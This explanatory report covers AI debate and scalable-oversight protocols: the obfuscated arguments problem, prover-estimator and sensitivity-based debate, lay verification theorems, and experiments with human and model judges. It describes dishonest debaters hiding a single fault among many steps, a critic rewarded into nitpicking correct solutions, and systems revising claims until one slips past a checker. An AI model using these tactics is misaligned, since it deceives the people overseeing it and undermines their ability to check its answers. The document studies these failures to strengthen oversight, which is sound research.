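A strict burden of proof rejects true claims that nobody can prove briefly. The OpenAI team came to think that experts can be justifiably confident about far more than they can prove in steps that a layperson could check. An expert may trust a concept after years of using it and have no short argument for it. The DeepMind rule has this problem even in mathematics. Under its instructions, the judge must declare the solver the winner if the final answer is correct, but must also mark a solution incorrect if it depends on an unproved advanced result. A solver who reaches the correct answer by citing a real theorem without proving it could therefore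 lose.

A strict judge might lead the patient to turn down a good drug. Doctors may have prescribed an old medicine for decades without anyone running a trial that counted how many people stopped taking it. "Most patients can stay on it" could be true, and the judge would still reject it. A separate verdict of "not established" would at least avoid telling her that the claim is false. It isn't clear how well this would work in training. Kenton and colleagues report that allowing draws did no better in preliminary experiments than training without a critic, though a draw between debaters is not quite the same as a verdict that the evidence is missing.

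Strict burdens also give the critic an easy way to win, because every definition contains words the critic can question. After the speaker defines "well tolerated" as few patients having severe side effects, the critic can ask what "severe" means, and then what counts as a "side effect". The DeepMind critic learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as by asking whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. This sometimes won it a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. In another debate, it claimed that a correct solution mishandled a special case, but the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

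The critic ended up nitpicking even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. So did a version told not to suggest that a solution was correct even if it could find no mistake. Both nitpicked because they were rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong.

The patient can't check the medicine herself, as that judge checked the algebra, so she needs the critic to show why its question matters. Six patients in the trial had severe side effects, and the claim that fewer than 2% did would be false if the number were ten. If the critic asks whether "severe" includes a night in hospital for observation, it should also have to show that counting those patients would add at least four cases. Otherwise the claim stands, and she doesn't need to decide what "severe" should mean.

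## Precise arguments that nobody can refute

A debater can define every term, name a finding that would refute each claim, accept the burden of proof, and still win with a false argument if neither side can find the mistake in it. The critic may be sure that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step to challenge, and under the OpenAI team's 2019 rules an argument stands unless the critic can show a flaw in it.

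The team met an argument it couldn't refute in a debate about whether one of two pipes would squirt water farther than the other. Barnes argued both sides. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure in a moving fluid to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this was wrong but couldn't point to the faulty step. She had a separate argument against the conclusion, based on the impossibility of perpetual motion, and a judge might have found it more convincing. But the team's rules were meant to let a judge settle a debate on one small claim, without comparing two whole cases.

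Cross-examination doesn't solve this problem. Copies of the dishonest debater can all give the same clear answer about each step, because the argument doesn't depend on switching meanings.

### One fault in a thousand steps

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument fails because a few of its many steps are faulty. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are faulty. As far as their team could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question the team had been studying.

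To defend a false claim, a debater picks a related statement that has about a 50% chance of being true. It then argues that the statement is true and that the statement implies the claim. One of these two steps must be wrong, but neither debater knows which. The debater defends both steps in the same way, and repeats this for each new step. In a version that Barnes and Christiano work out in formal logic, every true step splits into two true ones, and every false step splits into one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and exactly one of them is false.

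If one step in a 1,000-step argument is faulty, an honest critic who has time to inspect 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. For a 90% chance, the critic would have to inspect 900 steps. A judge who initially thought the argument was as likely to be sound as not should raise the probability that it is sound only from 50% to about 50.5% after seeing 20 sound steps.

The critic would do much better if a false conclusion needed more faults. With 50 faulty steps among the 1,000, a critic who inspected 20 would find at least one about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may only let us trust arguments that are small enough to search, or that are correct unless they contain many mistakes.

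### Why the obvious replies fail

Honest arguments can be long and depend on every step, so a judge who refused to accept any argument of that kind would reject some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out honest arguments for two of their physics answers, and each reached about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. At the final steps, the largest disagreement was between one debater who was almost certain and another who was 96% confident. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a step to rule for the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably asking too much.

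The critic could instead say, "There is an error somewhere, but I can't tell you where." This may be honest, but a liar can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number so large that finding its factors is impractical, although a quick test shows that it has some. The honest debater presents the test and a proof that it works. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but reliably telling which would amount to being able to factor the number. The dishonest debater also says that there is a mistake in the proof but that it can't find it. A judge who checks one step will always find it correct in the honest argument and almost always in the dishonest one.

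In this example, the honest debater can reasonably answer that a mistake in a short proof should be fairly easy to find, while a factor of a huge number is not, so failing to find a mistake is much stronger evidence that none exists. Barnes and Christiano accept this and don't expect the example to defeat a real debate. They think the physics arguments are harder to tell apart, since an expert's only reason for distrusting one may be an intuition that the judge doesn't share.

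Another option is to write out the whole argument and check every step, as doubly-efficient debate does. This works if the argument is short enough to write out.

### Letting the critic put a number on its doubt

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes what the critic has to do. The critic no longer has to find the mistake, and only has to give reasonable odds on where it might be. In Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the same protocol, Alice is the prover, who makes the argument, and Bob is the estimator, who doubts it. The debate goes like this:

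1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The more likely he thinks her answer is, the better her chance of a small opening reward.
2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's number for it is too high, too low or about right.
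5. Alice breaks that subclaim down in turn, and Bob gives probabilities for the pieces. If they don't fit the number he gave before, and Alice predicted the direction of the mismatch, she gains at his expense. If she predicted the wrong direction, she pays him. If she said "about right", neither gains.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim directly, and that verdict takes the place of Bob's new numbers.

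The stakes rise steeply from round to round, so that catching Bob late makes up for everything Alice lost earlier.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors because there are none below X and none above it. Bob gives the first subclaim a 50% chance of being true, and the second a 0% chance if the first is true. Together these numbers imply that Alice's main claim is certainly false, as Bob said at the start. To exploit an error in his estimates, Alice has to say whether 50% is too high or too low, and she can't do that without knowing where the factors are.

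The same thing happens with 1,000 steps and one hidden fault. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob spreads his doubt evenly, giving each step a 0.1% chance of being the faulty one. Alice will almost certainly pick a sound step, so his estimate will be off by only 0.1 percentage points and she will earn almost nothing.

### When the conclusion hinges on tiny changes

Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are sound and Bob is the liar. He can give the same numbers and claim that one step is faulty but that he doesn't know which. Each number is still off by only 0.1 points, so Alice again earns next to nothing, although this time she is right.

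An honest prover therefore needs an argument in which small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls such an argument stable. Given a tolerance ε and a factor ρ less than 1, an argument is stable if changing each subclaim's probability by less than ε from its correct value always changes the conclusion's probability by less than ρ × ε. The main theorem sets ρ at one half, so if ε is 10 percentage points, the conclusion's probability must change by less than 5 points.

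Three true subclaims are enough to show the difference. Suppose that Bob doubts each a little, giving it a 90% chance whatever happens with the others:

| How the subclaims support the conclusion | Probability of the conclusion | Shift from 100% |
|---|---|---|
| All three must be true | 73% | 27 points |
| Any two are enough | 97% | 3 points |

In the first case, Bob's small doubts grow into a large one. In the second they shrink, so to deny the conclusion he has to deny some subclaim by a wide margin, and Alice can catch him there.

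In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that the definition of a stable argument excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples she and Christiano had originally given. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most questions have stable arguments.

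### What the theorem guarantees

If Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim, she can earn a positive average reward by being honest, however much computing power Bob has. If she lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to zero, even when her argument is unstable, and it needs only moderately more computing power than hers. But Alice can lose the debate despite being honest if her argument is unstable.

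When both conditions hold reliably and training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 4ε. If the tolerance ε is 1%, she is correct more than 96% of the time. This is an average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer to any particular one.

"Moderately more computing power" also allows for a large constant factor here. The bound on the size of Bob's strategy includes a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about a million for 10 subclaims and a trillion for 20, but it counts as a constant because it doesn't grow with the length of the question. The proof also builds Bob's strategy using a procedure that nobody could run, since it needs the true answers. It shows that a good estimator exists, but training would still have to find one.

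Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. Irving explained in the comments that if Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to steer the argument in ways Bob can't defend against.

One way to make an argument stable is to back each basic judgement with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. This only works if the pieces are independent, which the protocol doesn't check. Five articles that call the migraine drug well tolerated may seem independent, but if they all rely on the 2024 trial, one mistake in the trial report could make them all wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge given three pieces of evidence could accurately say whether they are independent. A patient would often have no way of knowing whether the articles rely on the same trial.

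This report covers one attempt to train language models with this protocol, and it went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used questions about long passages, with a stronger model in place of the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. That may be right, but they used small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which seem to have struggled with the basic task. They also didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the protocol handles obfuscation.

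### Choosing a subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that doesn't need Bob's probabilities. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, following set odds, and Alice has to defend it in the next round. A person judges the last round.

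In the main example, Alice says that an assumption in a research project is justified because most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If there are 99 papers, she needs 50. If she says that 66 support her and her conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one of the 66 at random. If she says that exactly 50 support her, a single error is enough to overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it is only 1 in 50.

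The general definition of sensitivity gives each subclaim a weight, such that any set of changes that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, each needs a weight of only 1/17, for a sensitivity of about 3.9, but with 50, each needs a weight of 1, for a sensitivity of 50. If Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, his chance of picking an error is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

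Here is how a critic who can inspect 20 subclaims would do if Alice's conclusion is false and she has made as few errors as possible:

| Alice's argument | Errors needed | Sensitivity | Chance that 20 checks find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 steps are sound | 1 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | 40% |
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 3.9 | 99.9% |

Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers. He doesn't need an opinion about which ones are wrong. Li and colleagues show that their protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, with stronger guarantees. Their protocol works on each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for either debater whatever the other does.

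The number of debates needed to catch a false answer depends on how many rounds each debate has. If the sensitivity is at most ρ in each of d rounds, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With a sensitivity of 4 and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024, so a 90% chance of catching the false answer could take about 2,400 debates. This is a lot, but if each claim has 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at the lowest level would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

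Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask human judges questions. When the sensitivity is at least 4 in each of five rounds, getting the right answer 90% of the time takes at least 819 human judgements, even with an honest critic. A protocol that needs fewer would have to use further knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

### Which everyday claims qualify

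These results are proofs about idealised debaters and judges. In them, an honest Alice can answer every subclaim, and the person's answer to the last small question is correct by definition. Everyone agrees beforehand on the rule that connects the subclaims to the conclusion, such as "if most papers support it, it is true". That rule can still be vague, because the debaters may disagree about what counts as support, and the proofs assume that every subclaim has a right answer.

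With those cautions, the claims most likely to qualify rest on many separate observations, more than they need. "Most guests found the hotel clean" is a good candidate if 80% of several hundred reviews say so and the reviews are genuine. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is another, since the evidence would still support it if any one study were discarded.

Two precise claims about the same trial can differ greatly in how hard they are to refute. In the invented migraine trial, 230 of the 500 patients on the drug had their migraine days cut by half or more, and the claim required at least 200. If the claim is false, at least 31 of those 230 records are wrong, so checking one at random would expose an error at least 13% of the time. Now suppose a system claims that fewer than 5% of the patients stopped taking the drug because of side effects, and reports that 20 stopped and 480 did not. This claim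 would be false if just 5 of the 480 records were wrong, so a random check might expose an error only 1% of the time. Anyone who trusts the trial report can just read the total, but a critic who has to check the records behind it would find the second claim much harder to refute.

Claims that require every part to be correct don't have stable arguments. A mathematical proof fails if one step fails, and a conference schedule isn't free of conflicts if it contains one. Similarly, "none of your six medicines interact with each other" is false if any of the 15 pairs interacts. The patient can look up 15 pairs one by one, though, so that claim doesn't need a stable argument.

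## Whether a lay person can carry out the check

The protocols for long arguments end with a person answering one small question, and their proofs assume that answer is correct. But a patient may open the trial report, read the wrong row, and reject a true claim. Zhang and colleagues allow for such mistakes in their model, where a person questions a single AI system that defends one fixed claim. No opponent points out the weak spot, so the person has to decide from the checks alone.

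### When enough checks have passed

The review works like this:

1. Before the conversation, the person fixes the claim, the records to check it against, the maximum number of questions, and a limit δ on the chance of accepting a false claim.
2. The AI system makes its case.
3. The person asks for a specific detail, such as the times of two sessions, and checks the reply against the records.
4. If the check fails, the person rejects the claim and the review ends.
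5. If the check passes, the person raises a running score, which starts at 1.
6. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ. For a limit of 5%, that is 20.
7. If the questions run out first, the person rejects the claim.

How much the score rises depends on how hard the check was to pass. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person performs correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does perform it correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

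q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

and each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄. If false claims nearly always pass a check, passing it hardly raises the score.

By the soundness theorem, the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the AI system says. This holds because each check on a false claim multiplies the score by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄, and otherwise ends the review with a score of zero. The average score therefore never rises above 1, so the score can reach 20 at most one time in 20.

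The completeness theorem is about true claims. If an honest AI system gives an adequate answer with probability at least a in each round, and the person needs k passed checks, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least

a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × aₖcₖ

as long as k rounds fit within the limit. Every extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail by mistake.

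### Ten requirements and one conflict

For illustration, suppose a small version of the conference schedule must meet ten requirements and violates one. The organiser writes down all ten before the conversation, so the AI system can't influence what she checks. In each round she draws one requirement at random, with repeats allowed, and asks for the relevant records.

If she never made mistakes, a faulty schedule would pass each check 90% of the time. Suppose she performs 99% of checks correctly. A faulty schedule then passes each check at most 1 − 0.99 × 0.1, or 90.1%, of the time, and each pass multiplies her score by about 1.11. Her score is 18.5 after 28 passes and 20.6 after the 29th, so she accepts. A faulty schedule reaches that score at most 4.9% of the time.

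If the AI system always supplies the right records, a schedule with no conflicts passes all 29 checks at least 75% of the time (0.99²⁹). If the system also fails to supply them in 1% of rounds, that minimum drops to 56%.

The result is very sensitive to how careful she is:

| Share of checks she performs correctly | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
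| 100% | 29 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 29 | 97% |
| 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 95% | 31 | 20% |
| 90% | 32 | 3% |

These guarantees are pessimistic because they count every mistake as one that could make the organiser reject a true claim, while some mistakes would still end in a pass. She could also improve her chances by repeating any failed comparison before rejecting the schedule. If her mistakes are independent, she would then accept a true claim about 99.7% of the time, and she would need only one more passed check.

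With a list this short, though, she would do better to check all ten requirements once. She would then miss the conflict only if she made a mistake on that comparison, which happens at most 1% of the time, and a true claim would pass at least 90% of the time. Random checks are more useful when a false claim would have to be wrong in many places. In the example of the 66 papers said to support a claim, at least 17 had to be misdescribed if the conclusion was false. With the same 1% error rate, 11 passed checks would be enough, and a true claim would pass them all about 90% of the time. If half the parts had to be wrong, five checks would be enough, however long the list was.

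Zhang and colleagues work through a less favourable case, a ten-session schedule with 100 requirements. The organiser performs 90% of checks correctly and has time for 20 rounds. Even if every round is a random check, she needs 332 passes to reach the threshold. She will therefore reject every schedule, good or bad, which satisfies the soundness theorem but is no use to her.

The lay verifier might prefer to follow up on whatever looks suspicious in the AI system's answers. This is sensible, but those answers influence which questions she thinks of, so it proves little if the system passes them. Zhang and colleagues let her mix follow-up questions with random checks if she sets the probability of a random check in each round beforehand. Only the random checks count in the calculation, so if they make up a fifth of the rounds, she needs 1,663 passes instead of 332.

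Small checks can also be better than one big check, because people make fewer mistakes on them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that multiplies two 20-by-20 grids of numbers. Redoing the whole multiplication would expose any error, but they assume that a person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so a wrong answer could be accepted 6.2% of the time. A quick random test catches a wrong answer only half the time, but requiring the answer to pass five tests lowers the chance of accepting a wrong one to at most 3.3%, which is within their 5% limit. The advantage depends on how tiring they assume each task is. When they halve the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, redoing it also meets the 5% limit.

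### What the arithmetic does with a vague claim

Suppose a patient reviews the claim that a drug is "generally well tolerated". The theorems don't cover a claim this vague, but the arithmetic can illustrate the problem. Any figure fits some reading of the phrase, so no check has a known chance of failing. This means q is 1, and each pass multiplies her score by 1. After 20 good answers her score is still 1, and she rejects the claim when her questions run out.

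I think this is the right default for a vague claim. As Zhang and colleagues suggest, an interface could report whether a check failed or the questions ran out, so that the patient doesn't mistake the rejection for a disproof.

Clarifying answers don't count as evidence either. If the patient asks what "well tolerated" means and the system answers that fewer than 5% of patients stopped taking the drug because of side effects, her score doesn't change. She has learned which claim to review, and the review of that claim starts with a score of 1. A system that explains itself well can easily seem to be passing a test when it has only been clarifying its claims. Clarifying questions also use up the patient's limited number of questions.

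Restarting the check with a new version of the claim adds a risk that the theorems don't cover. If the system offers a new version each time the lay person rejects one, and each false version has a 5% chance of getting through, she has a 40% chance of accepting a false claim within ten independent attempts. She should therefore settle the wording before she starts checking, and be suspicious of a system that keeps revising it.

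Once the claim is precise, the patient may need only one check. The row in the trial report showing how many patients stopped because of side effects settles the 5% claim, assuming the report is accurate. A correct reading never lets the false claim pass, so her chance of accepting it is at most her chance of making a mistake. If she misreads the number, reading the row again will catch the error. Rereading probably won't help if she has confused patients who stopped because of side effects with patients who stopped for any reason, because she will repeat the mistake. The limit c has to hold in every round, even after earlier mistakes, so she can't reach the threshold by repeating a check she misunderstands.

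In the schedule example, the person already has the list and the records, so the AI system mostly saves her the trouble of finding the right entries. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that she could have worked out for herself anything she learns from an honest system's exact answers. The guarantee is strongest where someone has already turned a claim into a complete list of checks. This is hard work, and a patient will rarely be able to do it for a medical question.

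### How often people get a check right

Zhang and colleagues ran no experiments with people and say it has not been tested whether people can perform these checks reliably. Studies of similar tasks suggest that a 1% error rate is optimistic.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 participants looked for errors in solutions to grade-school maths problems. Each solution had four to seven steps, and most contained a deliberate error, such as a wrong calculation or a missing step. Participants who read ordinary text detected 73.5% of the errors. Those who could step through a diagram showing how each number led to the next detected 85.6% and were slightly faster. The diagram came with a summary of the problem and colour-coded quantities, so it isn't clear which feature helped most.

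Comparing two session times is easier than searching a whole solution, so people would presumably do better on the schedule. But an average from an experiment can't simply replace c, because the theorem requires a limit that holds against a system trying to cause mistakes, for example by giving an accurate answer in a confusing way.

People also find ordinary facts hard to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 475 online workers research whether sentences written by an AI system were accurate. Working alone with access to the web, they were right 75.1% of the time. Between five and six people on average rated each sentence, and their majority verdict was right only 80.6% of the time. If five people were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The workers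 probably tended to make mistakes on the same sentences, in which case asking a few more lay people won't fix the problem.

In Ought's film-review experiment, a claim had to pass several human checks, one for each step of the argument behind it. At least four people judged every step. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing claims, including false ones. The best accuracy was 69%, using cut-offs that the researchers chose after seeing the results. With those cut-offs, the judges accepted only 1 of the 25 false claims, but only 10 of the 24 true ones.

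More than half of the true claims were lost even though the arguments had only about four steps on average, far fewer than 29. With a different cut-off, 12 true claims failed, and mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments contributed substantially to eight of these failures. An expert who supports a true claim with a poorly chosen quotation is like an honest AI system that gives an inadequate answer. In the completeness formula, both this kind of mistake and the judge's own errors count against the claim.

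### Explanations and evidence

What an AI system shows a person can make the check easier or stop them from doing it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge the truth of claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw only the claim, while others also saw passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT, or both. Another group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

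Explanations and passages helped about equally overall, with accuracies of 74% and 73%, compared with 59% for the claim alone. Explanations were also much quicker, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. The difference appears when the results are split by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right answer:

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
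|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| An explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

Participants did worse with a convincing wrong explanation than with no help. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, and some said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject. Participants who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself.

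Showing both sides helped people when the single explanation would have been wrong but made them less accurate when it would have been right. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the time, so the loss outweighed the gain. This set-up resembles double consultancy, since neither side replied to the other. About 42% of the reasons participants gave for their verdicts were about which side seemed stronger, which is easy to fake. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. The explanation for "true" repeated that he was third, and the explanation for "false" correctly said he was fifth. The claim was refutable, but participants in this group were not shown a source that would settle it.

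Si and colleagues used a 2023 model. Current models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but we can't infer from this whether readers would catch the mistakes that remain.

Jain and colleagues found a way to help people without encouraging them to defer to the AI. Their system searched the web and gave a verdict on each sentence. The researchers focused on the sentences where it was least confident. On these, the system was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority of unaided workers was right 71.3% of the time. When the system showed workers its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and quotations, they did better if its hidden verdict was right and no worse if it was wrong.

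In the best arrangement, the system decided the sentences where its confidence was high, and people decided the rest using this evidence. This reached 91.3% accuracy, against 87.7% for the system alone. As workers gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards an answer made them worse. A patient who asks one question about one drug has had no such practice, so she is more like the workers at the start.

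For the 5% claim, these results favour showing the patient the relevant row of the trial report before anyone tells her what to conclude from it. A debater can do this by quoting the row, as long as the quotation is accurate and the patient can open the report herself. She could still misjudge the claim, since participants with Wikipedia in front of them misjudged many.

### Whether the judge checks the critic

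An opponent can make the check easier by pointing out where an answer fails. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested how much this helps when the judge can see the whole problem and the proposed answer. A stronger model proposed solutions to 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles and argued that they were correct. In the debates, the same model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree with each solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison case, open consultancy, had no critic.

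The experimenters scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". The F1 score for "correct" combines the share of approved solutions that were correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge approved, and it is low if either share is low. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because it never identifies a wrong solution.

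| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

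For the three pairings that benefited, the critic reduced by 7 to 10 percentage points the share of wrong solutions that judges approved. The critic could give the judge something specific to try, such as an input on which a program would fail.

In these pairings, the critics were better at spotting wrong solutions than the judges were on their own, whereas in the other two pairings they were about as good. The judges in these pairings also worked through the critic's objection themselves. In a review of transcripts with correct verdicts, they did some checking of their own in at least 91% of full debates. For gpt-oss-20B, the figure was 82% in consultancy but 31% when there was a critic. It tended to summarise the two sides' arguments instead of working out who was right.

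Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more. All of the judges were language models. It is still a hypothesis that people would benefit under the same conditions, or that the results extend to subjects where no program can test the answer.

A patient would usually meet the first condition, because a capable critic knows far more about drug trials than she does. I'm less confident that she would check what the critic told her. Many participants in Si and colleagues' study relied on which explanation seemed stronger, though they had little other information.

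The simulations by Zhang and colleagues also show that questioning an AI system is no substitute for having something to check. One model answered science questions, and a weaker one challenged it and decided whether to accept the answer. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions, the weaker model Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 67% of Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. A stronger pair of models did better on the same questions, accepting 74% of correct answers and 37% of wrong ones.

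The weaker models had no list of checks to perform and no threshold to reach, so these results don't test the theorems. Their task was more like that of a patient who questions a chatbot about a drug until she feels satisfied. If a critic tells her that "31 patients stopped taking it", she has to decide whether to believe it, unless the critic also tells her which row of the report to look at so she can check.

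## How accurately non-experts judge after a debate

In most experiments on debate, people read the arguments and choose between two answers, and researchers count how often they choose correctly. This task is simpler than finding the right row in a trial report. People are usually more accurate after a debate than after hearing from one expert, and the difference is clearest when the debaters can quote a document.

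### Stories that the judge can't read

The first attempts to help non-experts judge through debate failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long passage to write a convincing case for each of two answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. These arguments didn't help people who had not read the whole passage to pick the right answer. Their *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

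Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with questions from the same collection, about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters, which the debaters could read and the judge could not. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew those words were in the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

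Judges made mistakes for different reasons in debate and consultancy. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes happened because the consultant kept the relevant evidence from the judge. More skilful speakers should therefore make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found this pattern when language models did both the arguing and the judging, and they also tested human judges. Michael and colleagues had found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing, but Khan and colleagues generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. They trained and selected 21 people, who made 953 judgements in the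 final test. These judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

Much of the rise from 60% to 88% probably comes from judges seeing parts of the story. The consultant could quote the story too, so the 10-point gap between debate and consultancy better measures what the opponent adds. These judges had also practised for weeks, and those in the 2023 experiment learned the right answer after every debate. A patient reading one exchange about her medicine has had no such practice or feedback.

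### Why a quotation settles more than an expert's reasoning

Suppose a judge must decide whether a ship's captain in a story knew about a leak before the launch. One debater says she didn't. The other quotes two sentences from the story, one in which she signs the leak report on Monday and another that gives Wednesday as the launch day. The judge can reject the first debater's claim without knowing anything about ships or reading the rest of the story.

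This works because both debaters have the same text, the text decides the question, and neither can change it. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

A judge can't check an expert's reasoning by looking up a quotation. In the OpenAI team's debate about water squirting from two pipes, the honest side could quote Bernoulli's principle word for word from a textbook. But the dispute was about whether the principle applied to those pipes as the other side claimed. No sentence in the textbook settles that, so the judge would have only one expert's word against another's.

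Even when there is a text to quote, the software checks only that the quoted words are in it, not that they mean what the debater says they mean. In Ought's film-review experiment, a genuine quotation about "rich kids" supported a false claim that the characters were in high school. Some claims are also easier to refute with a quotation than to support. A single passage can refute "the captain never apologises", but proving it would take the whole story, and Michael and colleagues' rules let the two debaters reveal at most about 2% of an average story in each round. A judge who accepts such a claim has to trust that the opponent looked for an apology and would have quoted one.

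A trial report can serve the same purpose as the story. If a system claims that fewer than 5% of patients stopped taking the migraine drug because of side effects, its opponent can quote the row showing that 31 of 500 did. But no row can refute the claim that the drug was "generally well tolerated", so someone has to replace a vague claim like this with a definite one before a quotation can make it refutable for a lay reader.

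Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold when the evidence is much larger than one story, such as the published research on a scientific question. They also point out that a stronger model may contain knowledge that is hard to cite.

### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested whether the gains from debate depend on hiding a text from the judge. The experimenters used language models as judges on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article that helped answer the question. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge had the same material as the debaters but was usually a weaker model.

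Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all three types of task. Debate clearly improved accuracy over judges answering alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judges couldn't, and even then it didn't help the weakest judge. Judges did better still when they were given the article.

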